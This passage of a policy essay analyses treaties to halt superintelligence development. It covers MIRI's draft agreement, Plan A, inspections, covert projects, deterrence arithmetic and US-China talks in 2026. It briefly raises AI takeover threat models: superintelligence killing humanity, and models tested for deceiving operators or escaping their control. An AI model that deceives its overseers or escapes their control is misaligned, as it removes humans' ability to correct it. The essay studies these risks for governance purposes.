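Reassurance that a rival isn't building can persuade more frightened leaders to hold back. Suppose another leader puts the chance of extinction at 50% and the chance that the rival is building at 50%. If nobody can stop either project, building is worth 40 to this leader and restraint is worth 35. If inspections lower the leader's estimate that the rival is building to 20%, building is worth 46 and restraint 50. The leader now holds back without any penalty or reward. Inspections of the rival would not dissuade the first leader, who wants to build even when sure that the rival won't.

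### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposed agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers could build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which other powers could join later.

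Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. For new runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, which people could keep using.

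Within 120 days, each member would also have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, into a declared site that inspectors could visit. A cluster of 16 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But the hidden cluster of 500,000 chips considered earlier could perform 10²⁴ in under 90 minutes. The training limit therefore offers little protection unless members also find the chips, so the draft has them track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

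The most controversial part is a ban on research. Members would prohibit or closely monitor work on better general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. MIRI's team says restricting research is normally a bad idea but sees no alternative, because better algorithms would steadily weaken the training limit. The team assumes that algorithms would become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in five years' time would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one within three years to give the same protection.

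If a state broke these rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then disrupt the project and, as a last resort, use force. A dispute process is meant to prevent unnecessary attacks. The draft treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove what the builder intended.

The weakest part of the draft may be its rule for inspecting suspected sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, avoids this with a 15-member council that needs only a majority vote. MIRI's team prefers a small council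 because it can change the rules quickly. Under MIRI's draft, the two powers would also keep spying on each other and receive all the coalition's data, so the accuser would still have other information after a veto, and using a veto would look suspicious.

The draft rewards membership mainly with access to chips. Members could own large clusters and run existing AI on them, while non-members would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power in member states, though the coalition could end that too. Access to chips gives small countries a strong reason to join, but it matters less to a country that makes its own. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could legally buy because it was building its own supply, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to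 keep humans in charge of military AI*. He also thought China was probably many years behind.

### Plan A

Plan A would slow AI development instead of stopping it. The United States and China would set a shared limit on AI capabilities and raise it over time. Each would audit the other's projects, and each could disable the other's data centres if the deal failed.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
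| Main limit | Computing used for training | Capability, with a limit that rises |
| General AI research | Mostly banned | Allowed, with published results |
| What members gain | Existing AI and access to chips | Increasingly capable AI |
| Protection against an open breakout | Low limits, inspections, sanctions and possible force | Audits and data centres that the rival can disable |

The rising limit makes keeping to the deal more valuable, because a state gets better AI without cheating. But it also makes a breakout faster. A state that left MIRI's agreement would have to start from fairly weak AI, whereas one that left Plan A in the late 2030s could already have systems as good as top human experts. MIRI's team warns that once an AI can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as how they train new models. Inspectors under Plan A would have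 to do this harder job.

The ability to disable data centres is meant to make an open breakout pointless, since a state that expelled the auditors could lose the machines it wanted to use. It is much less effective against a hidden cluster and could even make one more valuable. China's covert project in the scenario is tiny compared with the legal ones, but if the deal collapsed and both governments disabled each other's declared sites, the covert project might become the largest in the world.

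Each government would also worry that its rival might disable its data centres during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan. A government with this fear might secretly look for a way to prevent it, and its rival would reasonably take that as preparation for a breakout. MIRI's draft also includes remote deactivation as a possible tool, but the Executive Council would control it. The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block its use against them.

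People who agree about the danger disagree about how openly AI research should be shared. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one critic wants criminal penalties for spreading new AI methods, because researchers have made much of their progress by sharing ideas. One of Plan A's creators replies that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases. He is open to stricter rules if governments become willing to adopt them, and says a longer halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, might be better than Plan A. Another participant would slow progress mainly by restricting the supply of chips, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years.

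### When leaders suspect a hidden project

MIRI's paper warns that leaders who suspect a rival of hiding a project, but have no proof, may have to weigh the risk that the project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The paper does not offer a rule for deciding.

In the earlier race example, suspicion alone led a frightened leader to build. If that leader leaves the agreement, the rival has a reason to build too. A false alarm could therefore destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping.

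The covert project in the Plan A scenario needs about 14 years, so leaders may have more time than they think. A president who abandoned the deal would set off an open race that used both countries' entire AI industries and moved much faster than the covert project. It would usually make more sense to spend some of those years on inspections, spying and private pressure. This argument fails if the project is nearly finished or has stolen a powerful model, and the president may not know whether either is true.

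A worried government might instead stay in the agreement and start a small secret project as insurance. If both sides did this, each would be right to suspect the other. Negotiators could reduce the temptation by agreeing in advance on responses that fall short of leaving. For example, MIRI's draft would require members to switch off chips wherever inspectors could not verify their use. Members could also suspend all monitored training while they investigated an accusation.

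None of this would help much if researchers discovered a way to build superintelligence with very little compute. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant points out that the American and Chinese governments could then each run many superintelligences without the other knowing. The deal would survive only if each government was so convinced of the danger that it refused to build superintelligence even though the other might be cheating. The participant calls this a significantly higher bar than signing the deal.

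### Joining to slow a rival

A country that is behind in AI could sign an agreement to hold back the leader while preparing to overtake it. MIRI's team admits that its plan would give up the American lead in AI. Plan A has a similar problem, because a shared capability limit lets the country behind catch up while the leader waits.

The best reply is that a state's motive for joining doesn't matter much if inspectors can check what it does. A government that signs only to slow its rival still has to stop its own training. The danger comes from anything it can keep improving in the meantime. MIRI's draft therefore bans research into better AI chips, lets the council cap yearly chip production, and requires members to get consent from both the United States and China before buying equipment for making AI chips. MIRI's team worries particularly about a country that joins, builds a chip industry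 and then leaves.

This has happened with nuclear technology. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them would be one way to prevent the same thing with AI. MIRI's team estimates that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the technology required for superintelligence. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspections can be enough. Under Plan A, a state that left the agreement would have a large stock of chips, so the plan depends much more on the rival's ability to disable them.

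### Researchers who move abroad

A ban could also drive researchers to countries that haven't signed. MIRI's team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. It also cites the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. Because these numbers are so small, intelligence agencies could watch many of the most important researchers, but a host country would need to attract only a few of them.

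MIRI's draft would bar members from funding or teaching prohibited research, or hosting any part of it. The ban would cover a company in one country that paid someone in another to operate chips in a third. The host country would also have trouble getting chips. A small team without a large cluster could not train a leading model, but it could still look for methods that need less compute. Those discoveries are the most likely to undermine the agreement.

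Governments could give researchers a reason to stay. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, about as much as the US government has announced for the Genesis Mission, though some already earn far more. Plan A also makes moving less attractive by letting researchers continue their work legally at home. But even if researchers stay, non-members could still learn their methods from published work.

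Both plans depend on keeping non-members few and small. MIRI's team thinks that if the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with the current frontier in perhaps a couple of years. They expect almost all countries to join once the two powers do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members, gives some support to this, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons. If MIRI's team is right about superintelligence, even one such exception could be fatal.

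### Force against a nuclear power

An agreement backed by force is least convincing against the countries most able to build superintelligence. The United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, and Russia might refuse to join. A nuclear-armed government planning to cheat could reasonably doubt that anyone would bomb it.

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have a serious argument that threatening to attack a project is rational, even against a nuclear power. The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* compare a superintelligence built by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Suppose a leader thinks a project has a 50% chance of causing extinction, and that an attack would cut this to 10% but carry a 5% risk of nuclear war. For that leader, the 40-point reduction in extinction risk outweighs the added risk of nuclear war.

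The builder still has to believe that the other leader sees the danger this way. If the builder puts the chance of extinction at 1%, it may assume that other governments privately agree and are bluffing. If the attacker has overestimated the danger, it has risked a nuclear war to prevent a much smaller danger than it thought.

Most enforcement would not require bombing. Russia has few advanced chips, so denying it more could be enough to stop a large project for some time. If the United States or China cheated, the other could punish it by restarting its own programme. The leader in the earlier example, who sees a 20% chance of extinction, can expect 60 from restraint but only 48 if the secret project is exposed and both countries then race. Cheating is worth about 54 if the chance of exposure is 80%, so the leader holds back, but about 67 if the chance is 40%, which is enough to make the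 leader cheat. The threat to race is more believable than a threat to bomb, but carrying it out would put everyone in greater danger.

### Restraint without a treaty

Even before they are ready to sign an agreement, the United States and China could adopt Mazarr's proposal for mutual restraint and promise not to attack each other's AI progress. This would remove one reason to hide projects. But a promise that covered every site would also protect secret programmes, so the two governments could limit it to declared data centres. A state would then have to reveal its machines to have them covered.

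A government can also act alone and invite its rival to follow. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts about a week later. The two sides moved much faster than treaty negotiators usually do, but had no agreed way to check each other's cuts.

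A country's restraint may not reassure others if they can't check it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. Ken Alibek, the Soviet defector, recalled that his colleagues thought the Americans were just hiding their programme better. If an American president promised not to build superintelligence, Chinese officials might be just as suspicious unless they could see evidence of compliance.

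For AI, a government could publish the size and location of its largest data centres, let foreign experts visit them, or pass a law against funding superintelligence. It would give up much less by taking these steps than by stopping research. MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The team suggests that states start with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then move towards the full agreement in stages. Opening data centres to foreign experts can show rivals that a government's known projects are what it claims, though it can't prove that no hidden data centre exists.

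### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not show that the two countries are negotiating a ban on superintelligence.

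In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The incident channel was still under development the next day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials were due to settle the details within days. No public reports appear to confirm that the dialogue session planned for November took place or that the channel is in use.

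Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this promise, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Both countries could keep the promise and still build superintelligence.

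The incident channel could prevent some dangerous misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But a government with a secret programme might not report an accident, even when a warning was most urgent, because the report could reveal the system that caused it.

The two countries are also still in dispute over chips. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. They were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to the newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in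 Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

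## Does it help if leaders know they would die too?

It helps if they believe it. A leader who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone has little reason to build one. A leader who sees only a modest danger may still build one unless other states are likely to discover the project. As of late November 2026, neither President Trump nor President Xi appears to have said publicly that a superintelligence built by his own country could kill him.

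### The argument from personal survival

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so anyone who finished one would die along with everyone else. They add that leaders sometimes take great risks but don't seek their own destruction. They conclude that a leader who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence or have anyone else build it, and would therefore sign a ban, keep it and help to enforce it.

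Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them against its enemies, because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear holocaust. But North Korea still built a weapon that most of the world didn't want it to have. Yudkowsky and Soares compare finishing a superintelligence to launching the missile, because the system will act regardless of what its owner wants. A leader who thinks it will wait for orders, like a missile in a silo, could see North Korea as a reason to build one.

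Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some leaders might gamble if they saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but reply that the evidence doesn't support those odds. Even a leader who accepts the odds might not take the gamble. In the illustrative race example, winning is worth 100, mutual restraint 60 and extinction 0. The gamble is then worth 95, more than restraint, so the leader builds. If the leader values extinction at −1,000, the gamble is worth only 45, and the leader holds back. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much the leader cares about everyone else who would die.

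Yudkowsky and Soares rely on other governments to deter a leader who doesn't see the danger. They imagine the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believing that their survival depends on nobody building superintelligence. If those leaders clearly said that they would defend themselves against any attempt, a sceptic elsewhere would probably not risk it. This might work against a small state, but it would work much less well if the sceptic led the United States or China, because the coalition would then lack one of its two most important members.

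### How fear and detection can replace each other

The race example can show how much detection a frightened leader needs. Suppose the rival is keeping to a ban, and other states have a chance *d* of catching a secret project in time. If they do, sanctions, wasted money and lost trust leave the leader with an outcome worth 30. If they don't, the leader finishes the project, which has a chance *p* of killing everyone. Cheating is then worth

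30*d* + 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

while restraint is worth 60. Cheating stops paying when

*d* > (40 − 100*p*) / (70 − 100*p*)

| Chance that a finished project kills everyone (*p*) | Value of finishing undetected | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | More than 54% |
| 0.10 | 90 | More than 50% |
| 0.20 | 80 | More than 40% |
| 0.35 | 65 | More than 14% |
| Above 0.40 | Below 60 | None |

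A more fearful leader can thus be deterred by a lower chance of detection. Inspectors who would catch half of all secret projects could deter a leader who puts *p* at 0.20, but not one who puts it at 0.05.

Leaders' fear of dying is most useful against short projects, which give inspectors little time. If a project has a 20% chance of exposure each year, a leader who puts *p* at 0.05 will avoid only projects that take about three and a half years or more. That threshold falls to a little over two years if they put *p* at 0.20, and to about eight months at 0.35. A government that had stolen a powerful model and needed only one more year would face a 20% chance of exposure, which would deter its leader only if they put *p* at about a third or higher.

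All of this depends on what the leader believes. A leader who trusts the project's security too much will underestimate *d*, and one who suspects the rival of cheating will be harder to deter. For example, with *p* at 0.20, a 20% chance that the rival is also building raises the probability of detection needed for deterrence from 40% to about 48%, assuming that exposure of the leader's own project doesn't stop the rival's.

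Many prominent warnings fall in the part of the table where detection still matters. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade not unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the figure above 10%.

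A leader shouldn't use these figures directly as *p*, however, because they include the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in the next decade. If there is an even chance that somebody does, and the danger comes only from superintelligence, a 10% risk overall means a 20% risk once someone has built it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the true figure is far higher. In the example, they would not need to persuade a leader that death was certain, since a risk above 40% would be enough to deter one who trusted the rival to hold back.

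### How leaders have responded to personal danger

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev are the most encouraging case. In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Soon afterwards, a briefing on America's nuclear war plans sobered him. In November 1985 he and Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed a treaty that banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each country inspect the other's sites.

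They also had motives besides fear. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, and Reagan had proposed getting rid of many of these missiles in 1981, before he saw the film. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was still secretly running its biological weapons programme while Gorbachev negotiated the treaty. A government can sincerely fear one catastrophe and still cheat on an agreement about another weapon it thinks it can control.

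Political scientists have studied more systematically how leaders' personal fates affect their decisions. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans used data on leaders from 1919 to 1992 and found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. Their estimate allowed for the effect of crises on a leader's hold on office.

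Their book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) adds that how leaders expect to lose power affects whether they choose to fight. Leaders who expect to lose an election have little to gain from a conflict and much to lose. Leaders who fear a coup or revolution may face exile, prison or death, so they have less to lose by fighting. Chiozza and Goemans tested this on more than 80 years of international conflict and in a historical study of Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918.

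A leader who already expects a violent end might likewise take more risks with superintelligence. Suppose a coup is likely, so restraint is worth only 30 to this leader, and a successful project would make the leader safe. With no chance of detection, the leader would build unless *p* was above 0.70, compared with 0.40 in the original example. However, the research concerns wars and crises, and a dictator willing to risk a war might still refuse to risk everyone's lives.

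In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks statistically compared the nuclear records of personalist regimes, which are dictatorships dominated by one person, with those of other governments. The personalist regimes were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks argue that their leaders want protection against foreign intervention and that fewer people at home can stop them. Only a small number of countries have ever tried to build the bomb, so the finding rests on few cases. It also doesn't show that these regimes are more likely to succeed. Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi both ran personalist regimes that tried to get the bomb and failed.

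The same kind of leader might want superintelligence for protection and have few advisers who dare to tell him that it could kill him. If so, Way and Weeks's explanation implies that a secret programme would be more likely in the governments where a warning is least likely to reach the leader.

Age could weaken the argument too. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, so both have fewer years to lose than a younger leader. A leader might even hope that superintelligence would extend his life. In September 2025, broadcasters at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. But Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to leaders' concern for their children, which doesn't depend on how long the leaders have left to live.

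### Why a warning might not stop them

Leaders may trust their own scientists more than outside critics. In September 2026 Pentagon officials dismissed the latest extinction warnings as a cyclical panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). A president whose defence department contradicts a Nobel laureate may well believe the department. The problem is worse in a secret programme, because the people with the best access to the system usually depend on the programme for their jobs. The Manhattan Project's physicists assessed the risk of igniting the atmosphere themselves and got the right answer, but a leader can't count on an AI programme's scientists to do the same.

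A second problem is that fear may lead states to agree on a lower limit without removing the wish to exceed it. Suppose a treaty caps AI at a level where one further step would add one percentage point to the risk of extinction, and that taking the step secretly would give a state an advantage worth 5. A leader with 60 to lose would face an expected loss of only about 0.6, because the state would get all of the advantage but share the danger with the rest of the world. A leader who values extinction at −1,000 would face an expected loss of about 10.6, which is more than the advantage, and would stay within the cap. Some leaders would also keep their word even when cheating would benefit them.

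A cautious treaty can make this problem more noticeable. MIRI's draft limits training to well below the scale of today's leading models, so a country that went just over the limit would run almost no risk of killing everyone. Its leader could be terrified of superintelligence and still cheat slightly to get a better cyberweapon. Fear would stop that leader only near the dangerous point, and nobody knows where that is, so the treaty would need inspectors to catch smaller violations.

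Warning leaders about AI also tells them how powerful it could be. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI briefed leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. TechRound reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected models to surpass humans in most domains within one to two years, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI expected systems with "astonishing power" on a similar timescale. The executives also raised dangers such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and warfare. After such a briefing, a head of government could want a national programme.

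Scientists who warn a leader that a rival's superintelligence would be deadly could prompt that leader to start a programme to build one first, or could encourage a preventive attack. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee on uranium, an early step towards the Manhattan Project.

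The warning has to make clear that the leader's own project would be just as dangerous. This is hard if the people giving the warning also say that their company could build superintelligence safely.

### Ways of informing leaders

The simplest method is a private briefing, where a leader can ask basic questions without looking weak. Des Browne, the former UK Defence Secretary who wrote the RUSI commentary, says that learning in office how destructive a nuclear war would be made him feel an immense responsibility to avoid one. He now thinks superintelligence poses a comparable threat and that no state has an interest in anyone building it. His account suggests that official briefings can affect people in power, but he is only one politician, and an unusually receptive one who spent much of his career working on disarmament.

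A briefing for a sceptical leader would probably work better if scientists the leader already trusted had checked the evidence first. Those scientists could also explain what would change their minds. The leader can't judge who is right from a list of alarming predictions, but if the country's own engineers can repeat a test, they at least have results to debate.

Rival countries could go further and run such tests together. American and Chinese scientists might examine the same model for attempts to deceive its operators or escape their control, and then each report to their own government. Climate research offers a precedent. In 1983 American scientists, including Carl Sagan, published calculations showing that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", and Soviet modellers reported similar results. Gorbachev later said that the work from both countries had been a great stimulus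 to act.

Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, so the two leaders were responding to unsettled science. An AI test would leave even more uncertainty. If a current model deceived its testers, a leader could say that engineers would fix the fault before building anything stronger. If the model behaved well, the leader might wrongly conclude that a superintelligence would too.

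Washington and Beijing have not gone as far as joint tests. Bessent expects them to share testing practices, but they could still test their own models separately, and then neither president would have to accept the other's results.

Suspicion of spying is another obstacle. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value AI safety talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, and may say very little. The two sides could reduce the problem by testing a model whose weights are already public, although it would be less capable than the systems that worry them most.

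Leaders could also act on the warning by publicly giving the order against secret AI work that Scher proposes. Rivals could see the order, and an honest leader would lose very little by giving it. If a leader who was secretly building superintelligence gave the order, the project's own staff would have a reason to refuse to take part.

Such an order is still weak evidence of what a leader believes. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then expanded its secret programme. The order would be more convincing if staff could report violations to someone outside the leader's control, but a leader planning to cheat would be unlikely to allow that.

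### What leaders said in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When reporters asked Trump on 10 September whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned instead that the United States would be in a very bad position if it didn't "win AI".

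Later that month he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference, and called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he also said critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who didn't want it to succeed, possibly including China. To a leader who thinks this way, a warning about extinction may sound like an attempt to make his country lose.

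Congress was more receptive. On 16 September Hinton spoke at a closed briefing organised by Bernie Sanders. The other planned speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*). Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said afterwards that humans must control AI, not the other way round. Sanders saw a growing sense of urgency among members, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. But regulation remained stalled in the Senate.

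On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and called for mandatory testing before companies deploy models. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI reached certain capability thresholds.

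The statement doesn't mention extinction, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it doesn't directly call for a slowdown. The signatories include Germany, Canada and Australia, whose support would matter for enforcing a ban. But the United States and China are the governments best placed to build superintelligence, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that neither signed.

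Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council two days later. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei called badly managed AI a possible risk to humanity as a whole. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the British Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right". He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

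Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed both a pause in development and new international structures. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted open-source models and criticised unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony". Neither response suggests that the briefing changed their governments' positions. But diplomats normally bring prepared speeches to such meetings, so their answers are poor evidence of what any leader thought afterwards.

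Trump sounded less dismissive in November, after Democrats won the midterm elections. He told CBS that AI's risks were manageable and said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulation didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) says it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. VOA reported that at the summit in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it".

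The change could reflect the warnings, the election or both. Trump's main reason for building remained the same. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said in the CBS interview. To give up that reason, he would have to believe that superintelligence could kill him and that Xi believed the same about himself.
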